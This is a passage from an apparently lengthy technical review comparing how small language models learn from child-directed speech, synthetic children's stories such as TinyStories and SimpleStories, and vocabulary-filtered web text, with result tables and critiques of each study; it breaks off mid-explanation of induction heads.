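| Wikipedia, ordinary and simplified | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

GPT-2 learned grammar equally well from CHILDES and Wikipedia, and better from the BabyLM mixture. CHILDES came last for word similarity with both GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and last for grammar with RoBERTa. RoBERTa's grammar score of 58.4 percent is close to what Huebner and colleagues got from an unmodified RoBERTa trained on 5 million words of CHILDES, so the standard design apparently learns grammar poorly from CHILDES even with six times as much text.

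The success of TinyDialogues with RoBERTa is harder to interpret. Its utterances average 13 words, against about 4 in CHILDES, and they contain none of the false starts and transcription errors found in transcripts of real speech. Feng and colleagues also fed the models one whole synthetic conversation at a time but cut the other texts into fixed-length chunks, which may have affected the result. GPT-4, which wrote the conversations, had itself been trained on far more than 29 million words, so a model trained on TinyDialogues benefits indirectly from that text too.

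The same experiments tested whether it helps to present speech in the order a child would hear it. Feng and colleagues sorted the CHILDES conversations by the child's age, divided them into five parts, and trained GPT-2 on each part ten times before moving to the next. GPT-2 scored 75.6 percent on Zorro in age order, 77.6 in reverse order and 76.9 in random order. These differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs, and they are consistent with the poor results of curriculum learning in BabyLM. Shuffling the lines within each conversation lowered GPT-2's score by about 1 point and RoBERTa's by 2.4, and it also worsened results on word similarity, probably because a reply is easier to learn from when it follows the remark it answers.

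Padovani and colleagues extended the comparison to French and German. They trained small GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on 2.3 to 4.3 million words of CHILDES or Wikipedia in each language. On BLiMP, models trained on the two English corpora scored the same, 61 percent for GPT-2 and 59 percent for RoBERTa. On CLAMS, a set of minimal pairs that tests subject-verb agreement, the Wikipedia models scored higher in all six comparisons, by 5 to 16 points.

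Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, got the opposite result on the same test. They trained BabyBERTa models on 2.5 million tokens of English or French from either CHILDES or Wikipedia. In both languages, the CHILDES models scored about 59 percent on CLAMS and the Wikipedia models about 51, where chance is 50. But when they trained each model on both languages at once, with the same total amount of text, the Wikipedia model scored higher in both, with 63 percent against 54 in English and 60 against 59 in French.

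Binyamin and Sulem also tested how well the models understood meaning, after fine-tuning them on each task. In English, the Wikipedia model scored 45.6 on SQuAD, a question-answering test, and the CHILDES model scored 23.4. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which favored the Wikipedia model, but that model also led by 6 points on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

Their French XNLI results are less trustworthy. BabyBERTa scored 28 percent after training on CHILDES and 38 percent after training on Wikipedia, while guessing would score about 33 percent. A RoBERTa design trained on the same two texts scored 64 and 66 percent. BabyBERTa's low scores therefore probably mean that fine-tuning failed, and they exaggerate the benefit of training on two languages, which was reported as a rise from 38 to 62 percent.

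### Why the results conflict

The table collects the English grammar results.

| Study | Model | Test | CHILDES | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner and colleagues | BabyBERTa | Zorro | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-2 | Zorro | 78.3% | 78.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | RoBERTa | Zorro | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| Padovani and colleagues | GPT-2 | Zorro | 76% | 69% |
| Padovani and colleagues | RoBERTa | Zorro | 66% | 67% |
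| Padovani and colleagues | GPT-2 | CLAMS | 60% | 71% |
| Padovani and colleagues | RoBERTa | CLAMS | 57% | 63% |
| Binyamin and Sulem | BabyBERTa | CLAMS | 58.8% | 50.3% |

The results differ partly because the tests cover different grammar. CLAMS covers only subject-verb agreement, while several parts of Zorro concern questions, which make up about 40 percent of the sentences in CHILDES and hardly ever occur in Wikipedia. Huebner et al. and Padovani et al. both traced much of the CHILDES advantage to these parts of Zorro.

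Word frequency also affects scores. A CLAMS sentence might begin with "the author", and "author" appears 673 times in the Wikipedia sample but only twice in the CHILDES one. A model can fail such an item because it has rarely encountered the word in training. Padovani and colleagues therefore built two new sets of sentences, one with nouns and verbs that ranged from rare to common in CHILDES, and one with nouns and verbs that covered the same range in Wikipedia. Every word appeared in both corpora. The French CHILDES model scored 78 percent on the first set and 67 percent on the second, but the Wikipedia models scored higher than the CHILDES models on both sets in all three languages. With the CHILDES-based words, the gap was 9 points in English, 8 in French and 10 in German.

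This is the best-controlled comparison so far, and it is evidence against speech to children as a way of learning agreement. Padovani and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on memorising common phrases when the text is repetitive, whereas varied text pushes it to learn a general rule. The more accurate models tended to depend less on word frequency, which gives this idea some support, but the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance.

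The training objective also matters. In experiments by Padovani and colleagues, training on CHILDES gave GPT-2, which predicts the next word, a 7-point advantage on Zorro, but gave RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, no advantage.

None of this explains why Binyamin and Sulem found the opposite on CLAMS. They used less English text, a different small model and a somewhat different scoring method, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time. Their Wikipedia models had learned almost nothing about agreement, while a gap-filling model that Padovani and colleagues trained on Wikipedia reached 63 percent in English. The 8-point lead for CHILDES may therefore be due more to a training set-up that failed on long sentences than to the value of speech to children.

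### Learning from one child's recordings

All these corpora pool speech to many children, but each child learns from the speech around them. In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024), Qin, Wang and Lake trained six kinds of network on transcripts from three children, one child at a time, and on two comparison corpora. The networks consistently learned to group words by grammatical category and by meaning, and became sensitive to some rules of grammar. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes their performance as similar to that of models trained on larger, pooled datasets.

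A later study, *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026), found that the amount of speech matters a good deal. It used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children wore head-mounted cameras between the ages of 6 and 36 months. Each family contributed between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens. GPT-2 models trained on a single family's speech averaged 55 percent on Zorro. Training on the family with the most speech gave 58 percent, and training on all 20 families' 2.8 million tokens gave 67 percent. On EWoK, the test of everyday knowledge, scores stayed at chance, which is 50 percent. Feng, Tan and Frank suggest that talk at home may not contain enough about the wider world, and that books and experiences outside the home may supply the rest.

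Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed by several points in their scores, although retraining the same model on the same speech could shift its score by about as much. Feng, Tan and Frank searched 175 properties of the transcripts for the cause. The best predictors of a good model included how much the child said, how varied the grammatical sequences were and how strongly neighbouring words depended on each other. Some of these links may well be accidental, because the study compared so many properties across only 25 training sets. It also found that how easily the models could predict a word was no better than the word's frequency as a guide to whether children learn it early.

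Text alone cannot connect the word "ball" to a ball. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to supply that connection by training a model on 61 hours of video from a head camera worn by one child between 6 and 25 months of age. The video contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered about 1 percent of the child's waking hours. The model had one network for images and one for language, each of which turned its input into a vector. Training moved the vectors of a frame and an utterance closer together if they occurred at the same moment, and further apart if they didn't.

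Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures, and took the picture whose vector was closest to the word's as its answer. The model was right 61.6 percent of the time on 22 everyday concepts, using frames from the child's own video, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When they trained it on shuffled data, in which the utterances no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7 percent. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 percent on the same frames.

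The small model did much worse outside the child's home. With pictures of single objects on a white background, its accuracy was 34.7 percent across 64 concepts, while CLIP's was 99.4 percent. Some of its mistakes came from the recordings. Adults mostly mentioned the child's hand when the child was playing with sand, so the model associated "hand" with sand. Vong and colleagues point out that the model learned from still images, which makes verbs hard to learn, and that it went through the same recordings many times. Their result shows that a simple way of linking words to sights is enough to learn some common nouns from a small part of one child's experience, but not that children learn them this way.

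### What the models can show about children

Linguists have argued for decades about whether children could learn grammar from what they hear, or need some inborn knowledge of how languages work. If a model without such knowledge learned the same grammar from the same input, that would show the knowledge isn't strictly necessary. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) reviews the experiments and concludes that no model has done this yet. Its threshold is about 90 percent on minimal pairs, roughly the level of individual adults on BLiMP. The best model it reviews, GPT-BERT, reached 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million.

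The gap is wider for the constructions at the centre of the debate. To turn "The dog that can swim is barking" into a question, English speakers move "is", the verb of the main clause, to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Can the dog that swim is barking?" In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on CHILDES and found that they generalised in this second way, by word order. Bazin and colleagues report that newer GPT-2 models still hardly beat chance on such questions, whether trained on 10 million words or 50 million. But Padovani and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen in which training on simpler language, including speech to children, made small models more likely to follow sentence structure, and took much less text than training on Wikipedia.

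As Bazin and colleagues note, these failures don't prove that children have inborn grammar. A different network trained on the same words might succeed.

Other researchers use the models to study how children learn, which requires models and children to learn in similar ways. Bazin and colleagues doubt that they do, because the share of speech to children in the training text has no consistent effect on the models' scores. If the models learned as children do, they argue, more realistic input should help. One objection is that speech to children may matter less to children than people assume. The Tsimane, a foraging and farming people, address very little speech to their young children. Bazin and colleagues reply that the language around children is still speech of some kind, so the share of speech of any kind in the corpus should at least make a difference.

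That reply is only partly convincing, since a transcript leaves out much of what sets speech apart from writing, such as intonation and the situation in which people are talking. The finding of no consistent effect also relies on broad tests such as BLiMP, on which Padovani and colleagues' CHILDES and Wikipedia models tied. On agreement, the less childlike text produced much better results. This is stronger evidence than a tie would be that models and children learn differently.

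### Choosing text for a useful model

For practical uses, the evidence favours mixing speech to children with other text. Feng, Goodman and Frank got their best grammar scores from the BabyLM mixture. Huebner and colleagues found that BabyBERTa scored 83.8 percent on Zorro after training on CHILDES, simplified news and Wikipedia together, against 78.9 for the same amount of Wikipedia alone. When Binyamin and Sulem replaced half of their English CHILDES text with Wikipedia, the score on QAMR, another question-answering test, rose from 38.5 to 52.0. Wikipedia alone reached 56.4, so the speech was less useful for answering questions than the Wikipedia text it displaced. Speech to children most likely contributes examples of questions and conversation, which encyclopaedias lack.

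A model trained on a few million words is far from useful, even when the mixture is good. The best English SQuAD score from 2.5 million tokens was 45.6, while the original RoBERTa-base scored above 80 after the same kind of fine-tuning. CHILDES is also too small to supply enough text, since all of its English would fill less than a third of a 100-million-word corpus. Synthetic text isn't limited in this way. When Feng, Tan and Frank trained models on 10 to 200 million words of TinyDialogues, scores rose steadily with the amount of text on all four of their tests, including the test of everyday knowledge on which the family recordings had made no difference.

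## TinyStories and SimpleStories: fluent stories from very small models

Most of the models described so far learned from a limited amount of human speech and writing. TinyStories limits the subject matter instead. It is a large collection of short stories for young children, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a model with only a few million parameters can write a passable story after training on it.

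In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) wanted to know why small models wrote so badly. GPT-2 Small, with about 125 million parameters, could rarely produce more than a few coherent words, even after long training on web text. Writing English may take a larger network, or the network may have been large enough for English but not for English plus everything that people discuss on the web. If the second explanation is right, a small model should do much better when trained on text that has ordinary grammar but covers very few subjects.

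### The recipe

A language model that receives the same request for a children's story again and again keeps writing much the same story, even with the randomness of its word choices turned up. Eldan and Li therefore varied the request:

1. They compiled a list of about 1,500 basic words, roughly the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and sorted it into nouns, verbs and adjectives.
2. For each story, they drew one word of each kind at random.
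3. They also drew a random set of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral.
4. They asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a short story that used the three words, had those features and otherwise kept to words a three-year-old would probably understand.

If the list contains 500 words of each kind, there are 125 million possible combinations of three, so the requests hardly ever repeat.

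One request to GPT-3.5 was for a story that used the verb "decorate", the noun "thunder" and the adjective "ancient", and included a dialogue and a bad ending. In the resulting story, Lily lives in an ancient house and finds a box of shiny decorations in the attic. While she is putting them up in her room, thunder frightens her. Her mother hugs her and promises that it will pass, but the house begins to shake and the roof falls on the decorations.

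Large models don't always use simple words when asked to. One story in the collection contains "ancient", a hard word for a three-year-old, and another had to include "network". *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (2023) tested 750 stories by language models and found none that stayed within the vocabulary of children aged six or under.

### What the small models wrote

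Eldan and Li trained GPT-type models on the stories. Most of the models had between 1 million and 35 million parameters, and each took at most 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

TinyStories compares one of these models, with 28 million parameters, to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion and was trained on web text. Both models were given the same opening, in which Tom serves Jane some soup and she tastes it and makes a face. It ends mid-sentence with "The soup is". In the TinyStories model's continuation, the soup is very bitter, and Tom apologises and finds Jane some bread and cheese, for which she thanks him. GPT-2 XL's continuation says the soup is too old, and then an angry Tom tells Jane, "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter."

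A story can be completed well in many ways, so Eldan and Li used GPT-4 to grade the models' completions. They wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stopped mid-sentence, and had each model complete each opening ten times. They showed GPT-4 the opening and the completion, and told it that a student had written the completion. GPT-4 first commented on the completion, then gave marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. When the 28-million-parameter model continued the story of Lily and the thunder, GPT-4 gave it 8 for grammar and 7 each for creativity and consistency, and guessed that the student was between 10 and 12 years old.

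These are the average marks. The first four models have eight layers each, and the 33-million-parameter model has four.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| TinyStories, 2.5 million | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| TinyStories, 8.3 million | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| TinyStories, 28 million | 8.3 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| TinyStories, 33 million | 8.4 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
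| GPT-2 Small, 125 million | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Grammar emerged at smaller model sizes than consistency, and creativity lagged behind both. The smallest model already wrote fairly grammatical sentences, but they had little to do with the story's opening. Consistency then jumped by more than two and a half points between 1 million and 2.5 million parameters. GPT-4 gave its own grammar only 8.8, so raw scores for the three qualities aren't directly comparable, and Eldan and Li also rescaled each one to run from 0 for their weakest model to 1 for GPT-4. On that scale, the 28-million-parameter model scored 0.91 for grammar, 0.87 for consistency and 0.74 for creativity. None of their models scored above 0.80 for creativity.

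The number of layers mattered more for consistency than for grammar. Keeping track of who is doing what requires combining information from different parts of the text, and each layer gives the model another chance to do this. In one story opening, a girl called Lucy is stuck after her ladder falls, and a park ranger notices her. A model with one layer and 21 million parameters wrote that Lucy climbed the ladder and rescued Lucy.

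GPT-4 gave that completion 7 out of 10 for consistency, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on its marks. The comparison with GPT-2 also favours the TinyStories models, because every prompt was the start of a children's story and GPT-4 had helped to write their training text. The marks show which model writes better children's stories, but they are a poor guide to broader ability in English or general knowledge.

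### Asking for a cat

Eldan and Li also tested simple reasoning. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog. Her mother refuses, and the prompt ends with "so instead she asked". The model should work out that Lily will ask for a cat.

| Model | What Lily asked |
|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, eight layers | "her mom" |
| 2.5 million, eight layers | "her mom if she could have a dog" |
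| 8.3 million, eight layers | "her dad for a dog" |
| 21 million, one layer | "her mom again" |
| 28 million, eight layers | "her dad for a cat" |
| 33 million, two layers | "her dad for a dog", to which her mother agreed |
| 33 million, four layers | "her dad for a cat" |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | "her dad", after which she got a Chihuahua |

Only two of the models wrote that Lily asked for a cat. The 8.3-million-parameter model had her ask her other parent for a dog, which many children would do, so its answer is more a missed inference than a foolish one. The larger models were also less reliable than this prompt suggests. In another prompt, Jack comes home when his mother is out and his father is in, and says hello to someone. The models with 8.3 million and 28 million parameters had him greet his father, but the four-layer model with 33 million had him greet his mother. That model correctly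 wrote that people in France speak French, whereas the 28-million-parameter model wrote that they speak English. These results, with one short answer per prompt, are evidence that some reasoning appears at around 30 million parameters, but not that a user could rely on it.

A model could also write fluent stories by copying its training stories. To check, Eldan and Li cut off 100 training stories after roughly the first 40 percent and had their models finish them. Most of the new endings were very different from the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training text. This rules out wholesale copying, but the models may still reuse plots and change the details, as Eldan and Li acknowledge. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote the training stories, apparently did this too. In one story Tim annoys Jen and her doll with a noisy laser, and in another Tom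 annoys Lila and her doll with a noisy horn.

### TinyStories-Instruct

Eldan and Li made a second version of the collection, TinyStories-Instruct, to see whether such small models could follow instructions. They placed a random selection of four kinds of instruction before each story:

- words that the story must include;
- a sentence that must appear in it;
- features it must have, such as dialogue or foreshadowing;
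- a summary of the plot in one or two lines.

TinyStories built each set of instructions from an existing story. The words and features came from the original request for the story, the sentence came from the story itself, and GPT-3.5 wrote the summary. A model trained on these examples learns that the instructions are followed by a story that matches them.

GPT-4 graded the models on 50 new sets of instructions. For following the instructions, the model with 1 million parameters scored 4.3 out of 10, the one with 2.5 million scored 6.9, and the four-layer one with 33 million scored 8.4. GPT-4 itself scored 9.3. Depth mattered here too. At the same width, a model with one layer scored 5.8 and a model with two layers scored 8.0.

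Eldan and Li also tested whether a model could combine instructions in a new way. They trained one on a version of the dataset in which a word list and a summary never appeared together, then gave it both. The words were "come", "road" and "sad", and the summary described a bus that envies a shiny new car, has an operation to go faster, befriends the car and makes the town happy. The model used all three words and wrote about the envy, the friendship and the happy town, but left out the operation. It had therefore learned something more general than the combinations in its training text.

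This instruction following is very narrow. Every instruction is a constraint on a children's story, given under one of the same few labels. The training text has no examples of how to respond to a question, a request for a list or an order to stop. The missing-combination test is only a small step towards testing whether the model can handle a new kind of request.

### SimpleStories

Interpretability researchers, who study how a network computes its output, took up TinyStories because a tiny network that writes real sentences is easier to analyze than a large one. For instance, Eldan and Li found a unit in their 1-million-parameter model that responded mainly when a story introduced its main character. But such simple text also limits what there is to find in a model, a limitation that *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) notes in its own TinyStories experiments.

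Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found that TinyStories was also very repetitive, despite the random words. The phrase "once upon a time" appears in 59 percent of the stories, and "a little girl named" in 17 percent. The collection contains duplicates, garbled characters and some violent passages, and the stories aren't labeled by topic. These faults carry over into the models. In a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, the strongest link between two tokens ran from the start of a story to the word "once", and roughly 6 to 10 percent of the strongest links involved garbled characters.

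Finke and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate a replacement, SimpleStories. Instead of three words, each request specifies a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device. Half of the requests add a point of grammar to demonstrate, and a third add a type of author, such as a poet or a pedant. One request was for 12 lyrical stories about responsibility, with secret societies and inner monologue. The requests also specify what kind of word a story should begin with and that word's first letter, so that the openings vary. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5 percent of the stories. The average reading level rose only slightly, from an American school grade of 2.6 to 3.1.

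Finke and colleagues trained models with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters on SimpleStories and compared them with the released TinyStories-33M. That model has 68 million parameters in total, because the "33M" excludes the table that gives each token its starting vector. A GPT-based grader scored 200 stories from each model for originality, coherence, grammar and overall quality. Finke and colleagues report that their smaller models did better than TinyStories-33M, particularly on coherence and quality, although TinyStories-33M nearly matched their best model on grammar.

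It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the stories, because the models also divided words into tokens differently. TinyStories-33M uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, most of them useless for a children's story. The SimpleStories models use 4,096 tokens chosen to fit their collection, including common word parts such as "un" and "ing". When Finke and colleagues trained their largest model with GPT-2's vocabulary instead, it scored 26.7 points lower on coherence and 27.5 points lower on quality, both out of 100. The better vocabulary may therefore account for much of the improvement, but they didn't test this by training a model on TinyStories with a vocabulary fitted to it.

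Researchers have applied the recipe to other languages. SimpleStories includes about 2 million stories in Japanese, and *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes Romanian models trained from scratch on synthetic fables. *Multilingual TinyStories* (Halder and Mukherjee, 2026) contains 132,942 stories in 17 Indian languages. Halder and Mukherjee generated the stories in seven of the languages with Sarvam-M, an Indian language model, and used Google Translate to translate the Gujarati stories into the other ten. They warn that the translated stories may be unidiomatic.

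### How many words this takes

These models are tiny, but they train on a lot of text compared with what a child hears. The English half of SimpleStories has about 2 million stories averaging 224.6 words, or about 450 million words in total. That is 4.5 times the larger BabyLM limit and 45 times the smaller one. *BERTtime Stories* (2024) reports about 373 million words for the version of TinyStories used in Eldan and Li's experiments, and about 440 million for a later version written entirely by GPT-4. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025), a collection of 3 million English fables averaging 325 words, has nearly a billion words. Even at Frank's upper estimate of a million words a month, a child would need 31 years to hear the original TinyStories once.

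Training on part of a collection might be enough, however. *BERTtime Stories* reports draft grammar and world-knowledge scores for a model of Eldan and Li's design trained on increasing amounts of the later version of TinyStories. Random guessing would score 50 percent on both tests.

| Words of TinyStories | BLiMP (grammar) | EWoK (everyday knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 55.5% | 51.1% |
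| 10 million | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| 25 million | 58.6% | 52.2% |
| 50 million | 62.8% | 53.0% |
| 100 million | 63.0% | 53.6% |
| 440 million | 63.7% | 53.3% |

Adding 390 million words of training text to the first 50 million raised the grammar score by less than a point. By that measure, this model learns nearly as much from a child-scale sample as from the full collection. But the scores level off far below those of good BabyLM models, and neither test measures whether a model trained on 50 million words can still write a coherent story.

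### Who did the learning

The word count also leaves out the text that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned from before writing the stories. A teacher model is a large model that writes, corrects or scores text for another model to learn from. When a teacher writes all the text, as GPT-4 also did for TinyDialogues, the small model benefits from the teacher's training on the web.

Some of that benefit comes from the stories' coherence, since one event usually leads sensibly to the next. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, had Llama 3.1 70B rate the coherence of several training texts. TinyStories scored 90 out of 100, while FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, scored 77.

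GPT-4 also narrows what the small model has to learn. It can write about chemistry, tax law and the Thirty Years' War, but its stories leave out nearly all of this and repeat a small stock of facts, such as that frightened children want a hug, in thousands of settings. In ordinary web text, a network would encounter each of those facts less often and among far more unrelated material. TinyStories therefore shows how few parameters a model needs once a much larger model has narrowed the training text, but it is weak evidence that a model can learn from little data.

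Help from a teacher doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison with a child, because children have teachers too. A parent has heard and read hundreds of millions of words before saying anything to a baby, and nobody adds those to the child's total. But no parent provides 31 years of edited prose written to a specification. None of this matters to someone who just wants a cheap model that writes stories, provided that a large model is available to write the training text.

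BabyLM's 2023 rules excluded GPT-4, but according to *BERTtime Stories*, the 2024 rules let entrants use text generated by GPT-4 as long as it stayed within the word limit. A 2024 score may therefore partly reflect GPT-4's web-scale training, which was not possible under the 2023 rules.

A teacher model can also help without writing any of the training text. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small on 90 percent of the BabyLM corpus, saving copies along the way. They had the copies complete the same fairy-tale opening 331,200 times. Llama 3.1 8B scored each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and the researchers trained the copies to earn higher scores, with a small bonus for length. After this feedback, a copy that had processed 90 million words, counting repeats, scored higher than one that had processed 500 million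 without feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of this interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary training.

That figure counts only the words the student received. It excludes the student's own stories, which could run to 100 tokens each, or about 33 million in total, and everything Llama had learned beforehand. Llama also scored the stories in both training and evaluation, so the student may partly have learned what Llama rewards. One sign of a wider benefit was that accuracy on Entity Tracking, which tests following objects between boxes, rose from 30.3 to 33.1 percent in the copy with the most pretraining. A copy that had processed only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but Llama still scored them close to zero. Feedback apparently improves a skill that pretraining has already started to develop, but can't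 replace pretraining.

### Outside the stories

Yam and Paek (2024) trained models on 10 million words from each of four sources, including one model with the same design as Eldan and Li's. On BLiMP, that model scored 57.1 percent after training on TinyStories, 57.8 after CHILDES, 63.0 after Project Gutenberg books and 65.6 after the BabyLM mixture. On EWoK, all four versions were within about a point of chance. Yam and Paek were surprised by the poor TinyStories results and suggest that 10 million words of it contain too few kinds of sentence. They made only four passes through the text, so longer training might have helped. Still, a model can evidently write well-formed sentences in simple stories but fail to recognise the better of two sentences of a kind that those stories never contain.

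The same thing happens when the task is writing. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick recreated the TinyStories recipe, using Llama 3.1 8B to generate two main collections of stories. One used the original child-level words, while the other kept the same structure but used vocabulary from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. They trained models on about a billion tokens of each collection and had them continue stories that weren't in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B rated the coherence of the results.

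A 33-million-parameter model trained on the adult collection continued openings from that collection about as coherently as Llama 3.1 70B, which is some 2,000 times larger. Its coherence fell sharply on openings from anywhere else, even from the children's version, which Llama had also written to the same plan. Only the models trained on TinyStories and on its close imitation could continue openings from each other's training data with some coherence. A good score on familiar openings is therefore very weak evidence of how well a small model will write on any other subject.

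The adult collection also casts doubt on the usual explanation for TinyStories' success, that simple language is easier to learn. Models trained on the adult stories became just as coherent as those trained on the children's stories, and did so sooner, scoring above 85 out of 100 after one pass through the text. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick argue that the stories are easier to learn because they are repetitive. They counted the distinct sequences of up to eight tokens in equal samples of each text and found far fewer in the synthetic stories than in web text. They also divided the coherence of each model's writing by the coherence of its training text. This ratio was close to 1 for the repetitive collections and much lower for web text.

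Their evidence against child-level language as the explanation is stronger than their evidence for repetitiveness. The two main story collections differ mostly in vocabulary and reading level, so comparing them is a fair test of both. But the repetitive texts were all synthetic and the varied ones all came from existing collections of ordinary text, so any other advantage of synthetic text, such as a single author's consistent style, would produce the same pattern. SimpleStories also complicates the case for repetitiveness, because Finke and colleagues made their stories less repetitive and still got good results. The two findings may be compatible if even SimpleStories is far more repetitive than the web, which seems likely for 2 million stories from one author.

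If simple words aren't essential, a small model could perhaps become fluent in some narrow adult subject. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did get coherent text from models trained only on synthetic news, sports reports or historical summaries. They did not train any model on a mixture of these, so their experiments don't show how broad a range a model this small could cover before its text became less coherent.

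## Web text reduced to simple language

Models trained on TinyStories and its imitations write fluently about very few subjects. Two research groups tried to simplify the language while keeping the range of ordinary text, from novels to recipes and computer code. One kept only passages of existing text whose words also occur in speech to children. The other had GPT-4 rewrite a sample of text in plainer words.

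### Filtering by vocabulary

Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, asked whether small models lack some abilities of large ones only because ordinary English is too complex for them. They took a list of 21,036 words from transcripts of speech to children, then searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection of web pages, books, code and other text, for passages made up almost entirely of those words. The filter also allowed numbers and symbols, but other words could make up at most 1.5 percent of a passage. When a passage went over that limit, the filter ended it and began a new one at the next sentence.

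This method does not need a large model to write the text, but it changed the subjects as well as the words. Books made up 4 percent of an unfiltered sample and 51 percent of a filtered sample of the same size. Wikipedia's share fell from 4.4 percent to 0.09 percent, probably because encyclopaedia articles rarely go 60 words without an unusual name.

The two filtered corpora contain about 2.1 billion and 22 billion tokens. Even at two tokens per word, the smaller one has about ten times a child's 100 million words, and the larger one about 110 times.

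Muckatira and colleagues trained 36 models on about 2.1 billion tokens each. They used 18 designs with between 1 million and 165 million parameters, and trained each one once on filtered text and once on ordinary text. They also trained two models, with 100 million and 165 million parameters, on the 22-billion-token corpus. Their best-known result comes from the larger of these two, which they tested zero-shot on eight tasks after removing every test item that contained a word outside the list. It averaged 64 percent, while Pythia 1B, which is about six times larger and was trained on ordinary text, averaged 62 percent on the same items and 61 percent on the full tests.

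| Simplified test | Guessing | Filtered text, 165 million parameters | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (likely causes and effects) | 50% | 83% | 68% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| MNLI (like RTE, with three choices) | 33% | 35% | 35% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 50% | 64% | 65% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 65% | 70% |
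| BLiMP (grammar) | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 42% | 56% |

The small model was clearly ahead on only two tests, and one of them, the simplified RTE, may have had only about 14 items left after filtering, because all eight models that Muckatira and colleagues compared have scores on it that are multiples of one-fourteenth. If so, the small model's whole lead over Pythia 1B comes from four answers, since Pythia 1B would be ahead by 63 percent to 62 without RTE. OPT 1.3B, a model from Meta, averaged 67 percent on the simplified tests. On the full tests, the small model's average fell to 56 percent, a point below the 160-million-parameter Pythia's. The claim that it matches models six times its size therefore holds only for simple questions, and even there the evidence is weak.

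The 36 matched models show the filter's effect more fairly. At 165 million parameters, the model trained on filtered text scored 65.3 percent on the simplified PIQA and 64.2 on the full version, compared with 56.5 and 59.6 for the one trained on ordinary text. On BLiMP, it scored 2.6 points higher on the simplified version and the same on the full one. On ARC-Easy, it scored 2.6 points higher on the simplified questions but 4 points lower on the full set, perhaps because school science needs words that adults seldom use with small children. Training a model of the same size on ten times as much filtered text barely changed the results on the simplified tests, with PIQA staying at 65 percent and ARC-Easy rising from 40 to 42.

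Muckatira and colleagues also had the models continue short stories, and GPT-4 graded the continuations. The 165-million-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens wrote about as grammatically and creatively as Pythia 410M, and more coherently than Pythia 160M. In one opening, Todd buys hamburger ingredients and goes home to cook. Pythia 160M wrote that he "makes the ham into a turkey," while the 165-million-parameter model wrote that his friends were already cooking hamburgers when he arrived.

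### In-context learning and induction heads

Muckatira and colleagues call these zero-shot results in-context learning, a term that more often refers to learning from examples in the prompt. For instance, a model given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" should continue with "late", even without training on listing opposites. Their models didn't benefit from such examples. On seven of the simplified tests, the 165-million-parameter model averaged 62 percent with no examples, 56 percent with one and 54 percent with four. The 100-million-parameter model stayed at about 56 percent throughout. Pythia 1B also gained almost nothing, so the failure isn't limited to models trained on simplified text.

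Much of the research on how models do this concerns induction heads. The attention step in each layer normally has several heads, each of which computes its own scores. An induction head continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If a story introduces Mrs Okafor and reaches the word "Mrs" again three paragraphs later, an induction head makes "Okafor" more probable as the next word, even if that name never appeared in training.

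This normally takes two layers:

1. In an earlier layer, one head adds information about the preceding word to each word's vector. The vector for "Okafor" now includes the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
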